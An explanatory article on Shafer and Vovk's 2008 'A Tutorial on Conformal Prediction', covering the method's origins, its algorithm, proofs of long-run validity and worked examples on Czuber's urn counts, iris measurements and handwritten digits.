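# Shafer and Vovk's "A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction" (2008)

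## Where the tutorial came from and the method it explains

Conformal prediction is a method in statistics and machine learning for stating how much a prediction can be trusted. Most prediction programs return a single answer, such as the name of a species or a price. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with at least the probability the user chose beforehand, such as 95%. The method builds on an existing prediction technique, which can be anything from a nearest-neighbour rule to a neural network. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) presents the theory and several worked examples in 51 pages of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

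Glenn Shafer, then a professor at Rutgers Business School, works on the foundations of probability and statistics. Vladimir Vovk is at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London. Their article grew out of a lecture Shafer gave on 1 February 2007 at the Workshop on Information Theory and Applications in San Diego. Yoav Freund and Alon Orlitsky, both professors at the University of California, San Diego, had invited him. *Curriculum Vitae for Glenn Shafer* lists an earlier talk, "Conformal Prediction", at the University of Tokyo in May 2004. Shafer and Vovk posted a preprint in June 2007 and submitted the paper to the journal in August, which published it in March 2008. The preprint and the published article differ little, but one difference affects the first numerical example.

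### Origins of the method

The method was about ten years old by the time of the lecture. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025) traces it to a problem about finite sequences. In 1980 Vovk became a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, the Soviet mathematician whose 1933 book gave probability theory its axioms. Kolmogorov had proposed a definition of when a particular string of zeros and ones looks like the outcome of independent trials. Vovk's first journal paper argued that the definition captured something slightly different.

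Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when each item is drawn separately from one fixed probability distribution. They are exchangeable when all their orderings are equally probable. IID data are always exchangeable, and for infinite sequences a theorem of Bruno de Finetti makes the two assumptions nearly equivalent, since every exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID ones. A finite sequence, however, can be exchangeable without looking IID. If the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are shuffled, every order is equally likely, so the result is exchangeable, but a thousand independent draws from those numbers would almost certainly have produced repeats. Vovk concluded that Kolmogorov's definition described exchangeability.

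In March 1995 Vovk met Alex Gammerman at a conference on learning theory in Barcelona. Gammerman had agreed to become head of computer science at Royal Holloway and was looking for people to start a machine-learning group. His first two recruits were Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, who was then working on support-vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of examples with as wide a band as possible. The three spent much of the summer of 1996 in discussion. Vapnik was hard to follow at first because he took the IID assumption so much for granted that he often did not mention it. Vovk had thought the assumption too narrow to take seriously, but he came to regard it as the most fundamental one in machine learning. He already had a theory of what IID and exchangeable data look like.

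Applying that theory to prediction is simple in principle. Each possible label is attached to the new object in turn, and the whole sequence is checked for how strange it would look with that label. Labels that make it look very strange are implausible. No computer can exactly calculate the ideal measure of strangeness in Kolmogorov's theory, so the group replaced it with cruder measures that a computer can calculate. Their first version used a support-vector machine and scored each example 1 if it was a support vector, meaning one of the examples that fix where the band lies, and 0 otherwise. Vovk believes that Gammerman's inaugural lecture in December 1997 was perhaps its first public announcement. The general method followed, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer treated it in full in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

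Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and statistics*, an editorial in Shafer's honour, date the development to the early 2000s. Vovk is one of the colleagues, so the two dates probably refer to different stages of the work. They also note that Shafer's part in it is odd, because most of his joint research with Vovk is on game-theoretic probability, which starts from betting and needs only very weak assumptions, while conformal prediction needs a fairly restrictive one, usually exchangeability.

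The tutorial is much shorter than the book and has a different emphasis. Shafer and Vovk concentrate on what it means for predictions to be right 95% of the time as data accumulate, on the meaning of exchangeability, and on other models to which the method extends. They leave out many of the book's topics, including every extension beyond the setting in which predictions are made one at a time and each true answer arrives before the next prediction. (Another exposition, published by Gammerman and Vovk in 2007, dwelt more on the theory of randomness and on Bayesian methods.) The book first explains the method for IID data and then points out that exchangeability is enough. In the tutorial, Shafer and Vovk assume only exchangeability from the start, hoping to make the logic clearer. They can do this because the proof never uses independence.

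### The conformal algorithm

Shafer and Vovk define an *example* as a pair made up of an *object*, the features that one can observe, and a *label*, which one wants to predict. The object might be a flower's measurements and the label its species. The user observes a new object, predicts its label, finds out the true label, and adds the completed example to the data before the next object arrives.

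The prediction is a set of labels called a *prediction region*. It is a *hit* if it contains the true label and an *error* otherwise. The user chooses the acceptable probability of error, ε; an ε of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

A *bag* is a collection that keeps repeated items but ignores their order. A *nonconformity measure* is a function A(B, z) that takes a bag B and an example z and returns a number, which should be large when z looks unlike the examples in B.

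Suppose, then, that there are n − 1 old examples and one new object. For each candidate label y the algorithm has four steps:

1. Provisionally give the new object the label y. This makes it a complete example, zₙ, which goes into a bag with the old ones.
2. Take each of the n examples out of the bag in turn and score it against those that remain: αᵢ = A(the bag without zᵢ, zᵢ).
3. Find the fraction of the n examples that score at least as high as the new one. This is the p-value of the label: p = (number of i with αᵢ ≥ αₙ) / n.
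4. Keep y in the prediction region if p is greater than ε, and discard it otherwise.

One of the candidates is the true label. With that label, the bag holds n exchangeable examples, so the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest. The chance that it falls in the top fraction ε, which would make the procedure reject the true label, is therefore at most ε. Showing that errors also keep to this rate over a long run of predictions from growing data takes a further argument. Shafer and Vovk point out that the procedure is an ordinary hypothesis test in the style of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory underlies most textbook statistics. Each candidate label is a hypothesis, and the region contains the hypotheses that the test does not reject.

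Because step 3 always includes the new example in its count, no p-value can be smaller than 1/n. Vovk calls this the "fundamental limitation of conformal prediction". At 95% confidence, the algorithm can't rule out any label until it has 19 old examples, because with fewer, every label has a p-value above 0.05.

The guarantee holds for any choice of the function A. If A gave every example the same score, all the scores would tie, every label would have a p-value of 1, and the region would always contain every label, which would make it useless. The choice of A determines what Shafer and Vovk call *efficiency*, or how small and therefore informative the regions are.

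Shafer and Vovk usually start with a method that makes a single prediction from a bag of old examples, then score an example by its distance from that prediction. If the examples are numbers, the prediction could be the average of the bag, and the score would be the gap between the average and the number. Step 3 uses only the ranking of the scores, so squaring the gap does not change the regions, but replacing the average with the median does. The only real restriction on A is that it cannot use the order of the old examples, because it takes them as a bag.

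This arrangement lets people use stronger beliefs about the data without making the guarantee depend on them. Someone who thinks the data follow a particular distribution can choose a nonconformity measure that gives small prediction regions if they do. If the belief is wrong, the regions may be larger than necessary, but the probability of error stays at or below ε as long as the data are exchangeable. Shafer and Vovk connect this strategy with the statistician John Tukey's longstanding advice to secure validity under weak assumptions first, then seek efficiency under stronger ones.

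### Predicting the twentieth count

The tutorial's first data set has no objects, only a series of numbers to continue. In 1900 the students of Emanuel Czuber, a mathematician who lived from 1851 to 1925, drew balls from an urn that held six, numbered 1 to 6, and put each ball back after noting its number. After every 100 draws they wrote down how often ball 1 had come up. Arranged by size, since neither of the methods below depends on their order, the first 19 counts were

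10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22.

They sum to 314, and the task is to predict the twentieth with 95% confidence.

Shafer and Vovk score each number by its distance from the average of all twenty, including the candidate. Leaving the number being scored out of the average would multiply every score by the same constant, so the region would not change. If the candidate is z, the average is (314 + z)/20. The candidate's score is then |314 − 19z|/20, and the score of an old count zᵢ is |314 + z − 20zᵢ|/20.

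With n = 20 and ε = 0.05, a candidate needs a p-value above 1/20. It therefore stays in the region if at least one old count scores as high as it does, and drops out only if it is strictly the oddest of the twenty. The old count furthest from the average must be either the largest, 22, or the smallest, 10. Putting these into the formula and cancelling the 20s gives the condition

|314 − 19z| ≤ max(|z − 126|, |z + 114|).

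No value of z at or below 6 satisfies the condition. For z above 6, the second term on the right, which comes from the count of 10, is the larger. The condition then requires both 314 − 19z ≤ z + 114, which gives z ≥ 10, and 19z − 314 ≤ z + 114, which gives z ≤ 214/9, or about 23.8. Since counts are whole numbers, the prediction is an integer from 10 to 23, a range that includes the students' twentieth count, 16.

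Running the four steps on a few candidates shows where the cut-offs come from:

| Candidate | Average of the twenty | Candidate's score | Highest score among the old counts | p-value | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16.15 | 7.15 | 6.15 | 0.05 | no |
| 10 | 16.20 | 6.20 | 6.20 | 0.10 | yes |
| 16 | 16.50 | 0.50 | 6.50 | 1.00 | yes |
| 23 | 16.85 | 6.15 | 6.85 | 0.10 | yes |
| 24 | 16.90 | 7.10 | 6.90 | 0.05 | no |

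For comparison, Shafer and Vovk use a formula that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1935. It assumes much more, namely that the numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with unknown mean and variance. For these data the assumption is nearly true. Each count is the number of successes in 100 trials with a chance of one in six, and such counts follow a distribution close to a normal one with mean 16.67 and standard deviation 3.73. Fisher's 95% interval for the nth number is

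z̄ ± t · s · √(n/(n − 1)).

Here z̄ is the average of the n − 1 old numbers and s is their sample standard deviation, whose square is the sum of squared deviations from z̄ divided by n − 2. The multiplier t is the point that a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.5% of the time. The t-distribution resembles the normal one but has heavier tails, to allow for s being only an estimate. The square root widens the interval a little because z̄ is an estimate too.

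For Czuber's counts, z̄ is 16.526, s is 3.306, t is 2.101 and the square root is 1.026. The half-width is 2.101 × 3.306 × 1.026, or about 7.13, so the interval is [9.40, 23.65]. Neither version of the tutorial includes this result.

| | s | Fisher's interval | Integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafer and Vovk, preprint | 3.32 | [9.55, 23.51] | 10 to 23 |
| Shafer and Vovk, journal | 3.31 | [9.40, 24.13] | 10 to 24 |
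| Recomputed from the 19 counts | 3.306 | [9.40, 23.65] | 10 to 23 |

The preprint's figures for Fisher's interval are what the formula gives without the square root. In the journal version the lower end is right, but the upper end must be wrong, because the interval should be symmetric about the average of 16.53 and instead extends 7.13 below it and 7.60 above it. Shafer and Vovk call the conformal prediction "exactly the same" as Fisher's in the preprint, but only "nearly the same" in the journal, because Fisher's interval now appears to include 24 and the conformal prediction does not. The preprint's conclusion was correct despite its wrong interval, since both methods predict an integer from 10 to 23.

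The correction supports Shafer and Vovk's argument that nothing is lost here by assuming exchangeability instead of normality. They qualify this by noting that their score is a distance from the average, which is an optimal estimator in several respects when data are normal. Their choice of measure therefore still reflects a belief in normality, though this belief cannot weaken the guarantee.

The exact match is also partly luck. With only twenty numbers, the 95% conformal region depends heavily on the most extreme of them, and here the single 10 determines both ends, while Fisher's interval uses the spread of all 19 counts. If the 10 had been a 12, the conformal region would have shrunk to the integers from 11 to 22, but Fisher's interval would still have been 10 to 23.

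## Why the stated error rate holds as data accumulate

A single conformal prediction misses the true label with probability at most ε. Someone who makes thousands of predictions also wants no more than about a fraction ε of them to be wrong. For separate experiments this follows from the law of large numbers, because independent events that each have probability 5% happen about 5% of the time. But successive predictions from one growing data set use many of the same examples. The prediction of the 101st example uses the first 100, and the prediction of the 105th uses those 100 and the next four. Their errors could therefore occur together. Suppose a predictor made no errors in 95% of data sequences and only errors in the other 5%. Each prediction would have a 5% chance of error, but the error rate in any one sequence would be either 0% or 100%.

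*On-line predictive linear regression* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2009) calls a predictor weakly valid if each prediction has error probability ε, and strongly valid if the errors at different steps are also independent. An extended version of the paper reconstructs how Fisher proposed to check prediction intervals like the one for Czuber's counts. The investigator draws a fresh sample for every prediction and ignores all the earlier samples. Fisher admitted this was a "somewhat unnatural attitude" for a researcher who wants to improve on old ideas. With a strongly valid predictor, the investigator can keep all the data.

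### Exchangeability seen backwards

To prove that conformal prediction has this property, Shafer and Vovk work backward from the last observation. Joe observes a sequence of values, writes each on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill, who can see the values but not their order. The sequence is exchangeable if Bill gives each possible order the probability it would have if the tiles were drawn at random without replacement, with the first tile drawn being the last value in the sequence.

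In their example the bag holds 4, 3, 4, 7 and 7. Two of the five tiles are 4s, so the probability that the last value was a 4 is 2/5. Five tiles can be arranged in 120 ways, but swapping the two 4s or the two 7s leaves the list unchanged, so there are only 30 different lists, each with probability 1/30. Drawing one tile at a time gives the same probability. To produce the list 4, 3, 4, 7, 7, filling it from last to first, Bill must draw a 7 (probability 2/5), the other 7 (1/4), a 4 (2/3), the 3 (1/2) and then the remaining 4. The product is 1/30.

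The proofs use two consequences of this picture. Given the bag of the first n examples, the nth is equally likely to be any of them, and learning the examples after the nth does not change those probabilities.

Shafer and Vovk define an *n-event* as an event that depends only on the nth example and the bag of the n − 1 examples before it. An n-event is *ε-rare* if its probability, given the bag of the first n examples, is at most ε whatever the bag contains.

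An error by a conformal predictor at step n is both an n-event and ε-rare. It is an n-event because the p-value of the true label depends only on the new example and the bag of old examples, not on their order. It is ε-rare because the ranking argument that limits the error of a single prediction also applies here. Given the bag of all n examples, each is equally likely to have come last, and at most nε of them have p-values of ε or less.

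### Why the errors are independent

The classical proof starts with the case in which the probability of an error, given the bag, is exactly ε at every step. Given the bag of the first N − 1 examples, an error at step N − 1 therefore has probability ε, and learning the Nth example as well does not change this probability. But the bag and the Nth example together determine whether the prediction at step N was an error. So the probability of an error at step N − 1 is ε whether or not there was one at step N, which means that the two errors are independent. Repeating the argument one step further back each time shows that errors at all N steps are independent, so the ordinary law of large numbers applies.

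The overlap in the data does not affect the stated error rate because the later prediction uses the earlier examples only as a bag, ignoring their order, while whether the earlier prediction was wrong depends on which example in that bag came last.

In practice, the probability of an error is often below ε. With 30 examples, no equal scores and ε = 0.05, only the highest-scoring example has a p-value below 0.05 (1/30, or 0.033), so the chance of an error is 3.3%. Ties can lower it further. If two examples share the top score, both have a p-value of 2/30 and no error is possible. Shafer and Vovk argue that making errors rarer can't produce more of them, but acknowledge that this step is convincing but only intuitive. They also don't address whether the conditional probabilities in the proof exist. They refer readers to the 2005 book for a rigorous treatment of both points.

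Vovk and colleagues reproduce the main steps of the book's proof. It uses a random number τ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each prediction, to define a "smoothed" p-value:

p = (number of i with αᵢ > αₙ + τ × number of i with αᵢ = αₙ) / n.

With 30 distinct scores, the top-scoring example now always gives an error, and the second-highest gives one when τ is at most 0.5, so the probability of an error is 1.5/30, or exactly 5%. Smoothed p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so errors occur independently with probability ε at each prediction. The ordinary p-value is never smaller than the smoothed one, so the ordinary predictor makes an error only when the smoothed one does. Its long-run error rate is therefore at most ε.

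Shafer and Vovk call the independence of successive errors the most important novelty of conformal prediction. The errors are independent for the smoothed predictor, and for the ordinary one when there are no ties. When there are ties, the ordinary predictor's errors may not be independent, but the bound on its error rate still holds.

The prediction intervals for linear regression found in textbooks also have independent errors, and Shafer and Vovk say nobody had noted this before the work on conformal prediction. Vovk and colleagues repeated the claim in 2009 and called the fact surprising. They corrected it in the extended version, writing that the property "had been known" but that earlier writers had not emphasised its importance. They credit two earlier papers, one building on the other, with establishing that the statistics behind the intervals are independent. Both papers used this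 to test hypotheses, not to predict. So the tutorial was wrong about who first noticed the independence in regression, but the conformal group did originate its use to justify a long run of predictions, as well as the general theorem that has regression as a special case.

### The proof by betting

Shafer and Vovk give a second proof that needs neither independence nor exact probabilities. It comes from their game-theoretic probability and turns Joe and Bill into players:

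1. Bill starts with $1, and Joe shows him the bag of all N examples.
2. Bill bets on which example came last. If a value appears on k of the n tiles in the bag, the odds treat its probability as k/n.
3. Joe reveals the last example, takes its tile out of the bag, and they play the next round with the smaller bag, until it is empty.

Bill can bet any amount for or against any value, provided his capital cannot fall below zero whatever Joe reveals. Joe can pick any tile and does not have to draw at random.

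Probability enters only through *Cournot's principle*. In Shafer and Vovk's version, a bettor who accepts the odds given by valid probabilities will not multiply the capital at risk by a large factor. Under the traditional version, which Vovk identifies with Principle B of Kolmogorov's 1933 book, one can be practically certain that an event of very small probability will not happen on a single trial. In the game, an event is unlikely if Bill has a strategy that never risks bankruptcy and turns his $1 into a large sum C when the event happens. The event's *upper probability* is the smallest 1/C that Bill can guarantee this way.

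The tutorial defines exchangeability backwards because the assumption alone does not fix the probabilities of the examples as they arrive, so it cannot set the odds for a betting game that runs forwards. If we know which examples have arrived but not their order, exchangeability does fix the probabilities for which one came last.

Bill's aim is to get rich if there are too many errors. Let S be the number of errors revealed so far minus ε times the number of rounds played. If S is at least ε, Bill buys 2S/N tickets, each of which pays $1 if the next prediction to be revealed was an error. Because errors are ε-rare, a ticket costs at most ε. If S is below ε, he doesn't bet. With n rounds left, this strategy guarantees him a capital of at least

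n/N + (S⁺)²/N,

where S⁺ is S, or zero if S is negative.

At the start n = N and S = 0, so the formula gives his initial $1. In each round S changes by x, which is 1 − ε after an error and −ε after a hit, so S² grows by 2Sx + x². The tickets bring in at least 2Sx/N, which covers the 2Sx term. The remaining x²/N is at most 1/N, and the first term of the formula makes up for it by falling exactly 1/N per round. In a round without a bet, S⁺ squared can rise by at most 1, so the same 1/N is enough.

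When the bag is empty, Bill has at least (S⁺)²/N. If the error rate was ε + δ₂ or more, then S is at least Nδ₂ and his capital is at least Nδ₂². So if

N ≥ 1/(δ₁δ₂²),

he has multiplied his money by 1/δ₁ or more. The upper probability of an error rate that high is therefore at most δ₁. (Shafer and Vovk assume that ε is below 1/2.)

If ε, δ₁ and δ₂ are all 0.05, N is 1/(0.05 × 0.0025), or 8,000. At 95% confidence, we would expect about 400 errors in 8,000 predictions. If there were 800, S would be 400 and Bill would finish with at least 400²/8,000 = $20.

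Shafer and Vovk's bound is looser than the usual form of Chebyshev's inequality, a standard but crude result, although they describe it as the same as the one that inequality gives for independent events of probability ε. The usual form includes the variance ε(1 − ε) and needs only 380 predictions here. The difference arises because Bill's reserve allows up to 1 per round for x², which averages only 0.0475 when errors occur 5% of the time. Even 380 is far more than necessary. If errors are independent and occur 5% of the time, the binomial distribution gives a 4.7% chance of eight or more in 80 predictions. The smoothed predictor's errors fit this description and the ordinary predictor makes no more errors than the smoothed one, so about 80 predictions are enough for the assurance that the betting proof gives at 8,000.

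The betting proof is simpler when ties make an error less likely than ε. Bill only needs to buy his tickets for ε or less, so ties just make them cheaper, and the proof doesn't need a random number to raise the probability to exactly ε. But Bill must see the whole bag before placing his first bet, so nobody could play this game while the predictions were being made. Later betting methods do run forward as the data arrive.

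### Models that keep less than the bag

Both proofs use the bag only as a summary of past examples that can be updated with each new example and that gives probabilities for the latest one. Other summaries can also meet these requirements. An *online compression model* consists of a rule for updating the summary and, for each summary, a probability distribution over the pairs of latest example and previous summary that could have produced it. The p-value of a candidate label is then the probability, given the summary that includes the candidate, that the latest example would score at least as high as the candidate does. The arguments about error rates still hold when such a summary replaces the bag.

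Per Martin-Löf, Steffen Lauritzen and Eugene Asarin studied such models in the 1970s and 1980s. Martin-Löf and Lauritzen started from statistical mechanics, and Asarin from Kolmogorov's ideas about randomness. All three hoped to derive familiar statistical models from less arbitrary principles. Shafer and Vovk use the models directly for prediction.

Shafer and Vovk's main example is the Gaussian linear model. In its simplest form, the examples are numbers, and the summary keeps their average and the sum of their squared deviations from it. For three numbers, the triples that share these two values form a circle in three-dimensional space, and under the model every point on the circle is equally likely. For more numbers, the circle becomes a sphere of higher dimension. If the model holds for sequences of every length, the numbers must follow a mixture of distributions, and in each of these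 they are independent and normal with a common mean and variance. This parallels de Finetti's theorem for exchangeable sequences.

For regression, each object xᵢ is a row of p numbers and each label yᵢ is a number. The summary keeps all the objects, the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ and the sum of the yᵢ². All sets of labels that agree with it are equally likely, and they again form a sphere. Shafer and Vovk score an example by the distance between its label and the least-squares prediction ŷ. Once the summary is fixed, ranking labels by this distance is equivalent to ranking them by the size of the usual t-statistic, which has n − p − 1 degrees of freedom. The conformal region is therefore the textbook interval

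ŷₙ ± t · s · √(1 + xₙ(X′X)⁻¹xₙ′),

where X is the matrix of old objects, s² is the usual estimate of the error variance and t is the point that the t-distribution exceeds with probability ε/2. If every object is the single number 1, this becomes Fisher's interval. The t-statistic varies continuously, so the probability of an error is exactly ε and the errors are independent without smoothing.

The Gaussian linear model requires normal errors around a linear prediction but lets the objects follow any pattern. Exchangeability doesn't require linearity or normal errors, but the objects must be exchangeable along with their labels. With K features and a constant term, the Gaussian intervals stay infinitely wide until step K + 3, while under exchangeability the wait is 1/ε steps. Vovk and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 100 features, for which both assumptions held.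 The Gaussian intervals became finite at step 103, and the exchangeability intervals at step 20 for 95% confidence and step 200 for 99.5%. Soon after these thresholds, the two methods gave intervals of similar width.

### Whether another method could do better

Validity would be less attractive if some other valid method gave smaller regions. Shafer and Vovk prove that, under exchangeability, none does so among the predictors that meet three conditions:

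- The region does not depend on the order of the old examples.
- The probability of a hit is at least 1 − ε for every exchangeable distribution and every n.
- The regions are nested, so that raising the confidence level never removes a label.

For any such predictor there is a conformal predictor whose regions always lie inside its regions or coincide with them.

The proof first takes any bag of n examples and supposes that the data are that bag in random order. Each example is then equally likely to come last, and the rival predictor may make an error with probability at most ε, so it can exclude at most nε of the examples when given the others. The proof then builds a nonconformity measure from the rival, in which an example's score is the highest confidence at which the rival excludes it. Suppose the conformal predictor keeps a label that the rival excludes at level ε. Then more than nε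 examples, including the new one, must score at least as high as the new one. Because the regions are nested, the rival would exclude all of these examples too, which contradicts the limit of nε.

The theorem does not help in choosing a good nonconformity measure. It shows only that looking beyond conformal predictors gains nothing if one accepts the three conditions. Shafer and Vovk concede that using the order of the old examples can be justified, for instance to exploit possible departures from exchangeability. They also warn that the result does not extend to all online compression models, and that conformal prediction is very inefficient in some of them. Vovk and colleagues later proved a similar theorem about predictors whose error probability is exactly ε, for a class of models that includes the Gaussian linear model.

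The second condition requires validity for every exchangeable distribution, but most work in machine learning assumes IID data, which is a stronger assumption for finite sequences. A rival predictor that had to be valid only for IID data might produce smaller regions. Ilia Nouretdinov, Vladimir V'yugin and Gammerman showed in 2003 that the possible gain is limited for classification. Their result used Kolmogorov's theory of randomness and so contained unspecified constants. Vovk points out that an additive constant of 100 in that theory can change a p-value by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

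Vovk's 2025 restatement replaces these constants with explicit ones. Let P be the p-value that an IID-valid predictor gives to a false label, and suppose the predictor ignores the order of the old examples. Then for any δ between 0 and 1 there is a conformal predictor that gives the false label a p-value P′ with

P′ ≤ (e(k − 1)/δ) · G · P^(1 − δ),

where k is the number of possible labels and e is about 2.718. G depends only on the true data and has an average of at most 1 if they are IID, so it is rarely large. Any false label that the IID predictor rejects strongly enough will therefore be rejected by the conformal one too, unless the data do not look IID.

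The constants are explicit but not small. For two labels, with G = 1 and the most favourable δ, a P of 0.001 guarantees only that P′ is at most about 0.051, which is just too high to exclude the label at 95% confidence. With ten labels the bound is about 0.46. These are worst cases, and a conformal predictor may do much better, but Vovk shows that a factor proportional to the number of labels is unavoidable in the central step of the proof. In *Set and functional prediction*, Vovk (2025) continues to study whether any IID predictor has a significant practical advantage over the conformal ones.

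## What the numerical examples show about the guarantee and its limits

The theorems limit how often a conformal predictor can be wrong, but they don't determine how informative its regions will be. Shafer and Vovk explore this with a small classification problem. The data are Edgar Anderson's measurements of 50 plants of *Iris setosa* and 50 of *Iris versicolor*, which Fisher used in a 1936 paper. The object in this example is sepal length, on which the two species overlap, although petal width would separate them perfectly.

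### Classifying an iris

Shafer and Vovk drew 25 of the plants at random, treated 24 as old examples and predicted the species of the last. That plant was a versicolor with a sepal length of 6.8, the longest in the sample. Their first nonconformity score is a plant's distance to the nearest plant of the same species divided by its distance to the nearest plant of the other species.

Suppose the new plant is a setosa. The nearest other setosa has a sepal length of 5.5, which is 1.3 away, and the nearest versicolor is at 6.7, only 0.1 away. The score is the ratio of these distances, 13. Only one old plant scores as high, a versicolor with a sepal length of 5.0. Three setosa have the same length, so its score is infinite. Counting the new plant, two of the 25 plants score at least 13, so setosa has a p-value of 0.08. If the new plant is a versicolor, the ratio is inverted and the score is 0.077.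 Seven old plants score at least that much, so versicolor has a p-value of 8/25, or 0.32.

At 92% confidence, the region contains only versicolor, the correct species. At 95%, it contains both species and gives no information. At two-thirds confidence, it contains neither, although the plant must belong to one of them.

For this reason Shafer and Vovk recommend reporting two numbers. The confidence, here 92%, is the highest level at which the region still has a single label. The *credibility* is the smallest ε that makes the region empty, which equals the highest p-value of any label, here 32%. (They define it as the largest such ε, but every ε from 0.32 upward gives an empty region, so they must mean the smallest.) A low credibility is a warning that the object looks unusual whatever its label. In this sample, 17 plants score zero because another plant of their species has exactly the same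 sepal length, but no other plant shares the new plant's length of 6.8.

Shafer and Vovk repeated the calculation with two other scores. One is the distance between the plant's sepal length and the average for its species. The other comes from a simple support-vector machine and is high for plants on the wrong side of its separating band.

| Score | p-value, setosa | p-value, versicolor | Confidence in versicolor | Credibility |
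|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.08 | 0.32 | 92% | 32% |
| Species average | 0.04 | 0.08 | 96% | 8% |
| Support-vector machine | 0.08 | 1.00 | 92% | 100% |

All three scores predict versicolor with similar confidence, but the credibility ranges from 8% to 100% because the scores define "unusual" differently. A sepal length of 6.8 is far from both species averages, so it is unusual by the second score. It is perfectly normal by the third, because it is on the versicolor side of the band and how far beyond the band it lies doesn't matter.

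One flower is a weak test, so Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 samples of 25 from the same 100 plants and made one prediction from each sample at 92% confidence.

| | Nearest neighbour | Species average | Support-vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 959 | 918 | 957 |
| – region with one species | 164 | 441 | 195 |
| – region with both species | 795 | 477 | 762 |
| Errors | 41 | 82 | 43 |
| – empty region | 9 | 49 | 1 |
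| – region with only the wrong species | 32 | 33 | 42 |

Two of 25 examples is exactly 8%, so a score without ties would give an error rate of exactly 8%. The species average has few ties and comes close to this rate. The other two scores have many ties, which make errors rarer, but the extra correct predictions are of little use because they come from regions that contain both species. The species average gave a correct single answer more than twice as often as either of the other scores.

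The method did similarly well when the label was a number. The 25th plant's petal width was 1.4, and the 96% conformal interval based on a least-squares line was 1.0 to 2.4. The textbook interval, which assumes normal errors, was 1.0 to 2.3.

### Why confidence says less than probability

The regions that contain both species or neither illustrate a point that Shafer and Vovk make early in the tutorial. Before anyone has seen the data, a valid 95% predictor has a 95% chance of being right, and it is safe to offer odds of 19 to 1 on it. Once the region is known, those odds may no longer be fair, because a region that contains every possible label is certain to be right and an empty region is certain to be wrong.

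In the iris results, the problem also affects regions with one label. Of the 196 one-species regions that the nearest-neighbour score produced at 92% confidence, 164 (84%) were right. The figure was 82% for the support-vector machine and 93% for the species average. Shafer and Vovk correctly report that wrong one-species regions made up 3 or 4% of all predictions, but a user who receives a one-species region needs to know how often such regions are wrong, which was about one time in six for two of the three scores. The overall rate of correct regions was above 92% because many regions contained both species and so could not be wrong.

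A 1975 paper showed that a gambler who knew the earlier observations could profit by betting at the odds implied by Fisher's 95% interval for normal data, though Fisher seems to have believed otherwise. Most scientists adopted Neyman's interpretation instead, in which the 95% describes the procedure and not any particular interval. Shafer and Vovk accept this limitation but argue that it is still useful to know that 95% of one's predictions will be correct, even if one can't assign each a 95% probability.

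Users often want a stronger guarantee, one that holds for the object in front of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for the others.

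No useful method can rule this out for every individual without further assumptions. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that a method with 95% coverage for essentially every object, under every possible distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length. The exceptions are objects whose exact features have a positive probability of occurring, as when the only feature is one of a few fixed categories. When the features are continuous, the data almost never include another patient with exactly the same values, and without assuming smoothness, similar patients could have completely different outcomes.

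A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Using 99.5% intervals for everyone achieves this, because even if all the errors fall in one such group, the error rate there is at most 5%. But these intervals can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better. They also give a method that can do better when the groups are limited beforehand, for example to sets of patients who are similar by some measure of distance, and show that how wide its intervals must be depends on how complex the collection of groups is.

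### Handwritten digits in two orders

The iris samples test single predictions. To see how the method behaves as data accumulate, Shafer and Vovk used the USPS data set of 9,298 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 grey pixels. They predicted the digit in each image from all the earlier images at 95% confidence, with the same nearest-neighbour ratio as for the irises. They did this once in random order, which makes the images exchangeable, and once in the original order. Researchers usually train on the first 7,291 images and test on the last 2,007, and the two parts are known to differ.

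| | Shuffled, all images | Original order, first 7,291 | Original order, last 2,007 | Original order, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 470 (5.1%) | 382 (5.2%) | 169 (8.4%) | 551 (5.9%) |
| – empty region | 286 | 265 | 142 | 407 |
| – one wrong digit | 181 | 102 | 27 | 129 |
| – several digits, all wrong | 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

In the shuffled order, the error rate stayed at about 5%. In the original order, it rose to 8.4% in the last part. Exchangeability would imply about 100 errors there, give or take 10, so the 169 errors observed are far more than chance would explain. Shafer and Vovk conclude that a 95% predictor will sometimes be wrong more than 5% of the time on real data, and that whether 8% is acceptable depends on the circumstances.

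Most of the errors were empty regions because of how the score is defined. A candidate digit's score is the distance from the new image to the nearest image of that digit, divided by the distance to the nearest image of any other digit. This ratio is at most 1 for the digit of the closest image and at least 1 for the other nine. Once fewer than 5% of the images score 1 or more, the cut-off drops below 1 and only the digit of the closest image can stay in the region. If the new image is almost as close to an image of another digit, the remaining candidate's score is near 1, so it drops out too and the region is empty, even if that candidate was right. With few ties, the true label must drop out about 5% of the time however well the score separates the digits, so with a good score most errors are empty regions.

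Users can see at once that an empty region is an error. When the predictor named a single digit, it was right 98% of the time in the shuffled order and 99% in the original order. The original order produced fewer misleading errors, in which the region is not empty but omits the true digit (144 against 184), and its extra errors were all empty regions. The failure of exchangeability therefore did less harm here than one would expect from the error rate. The theory does not ensure that such a failure will be as easy to spot with other data or another score.

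The shuffled data also show that the error rate can be correct overall but too high for one kind of example. The digit 5 is particularly easy to confuse with others, and the predictor's error rate on images of 5s was over 11%. Correctly labelled 5s often have high nonconformity scores, and the conformal algorithm compares them with the scores for images of every digit, most of which are easier to recognise.

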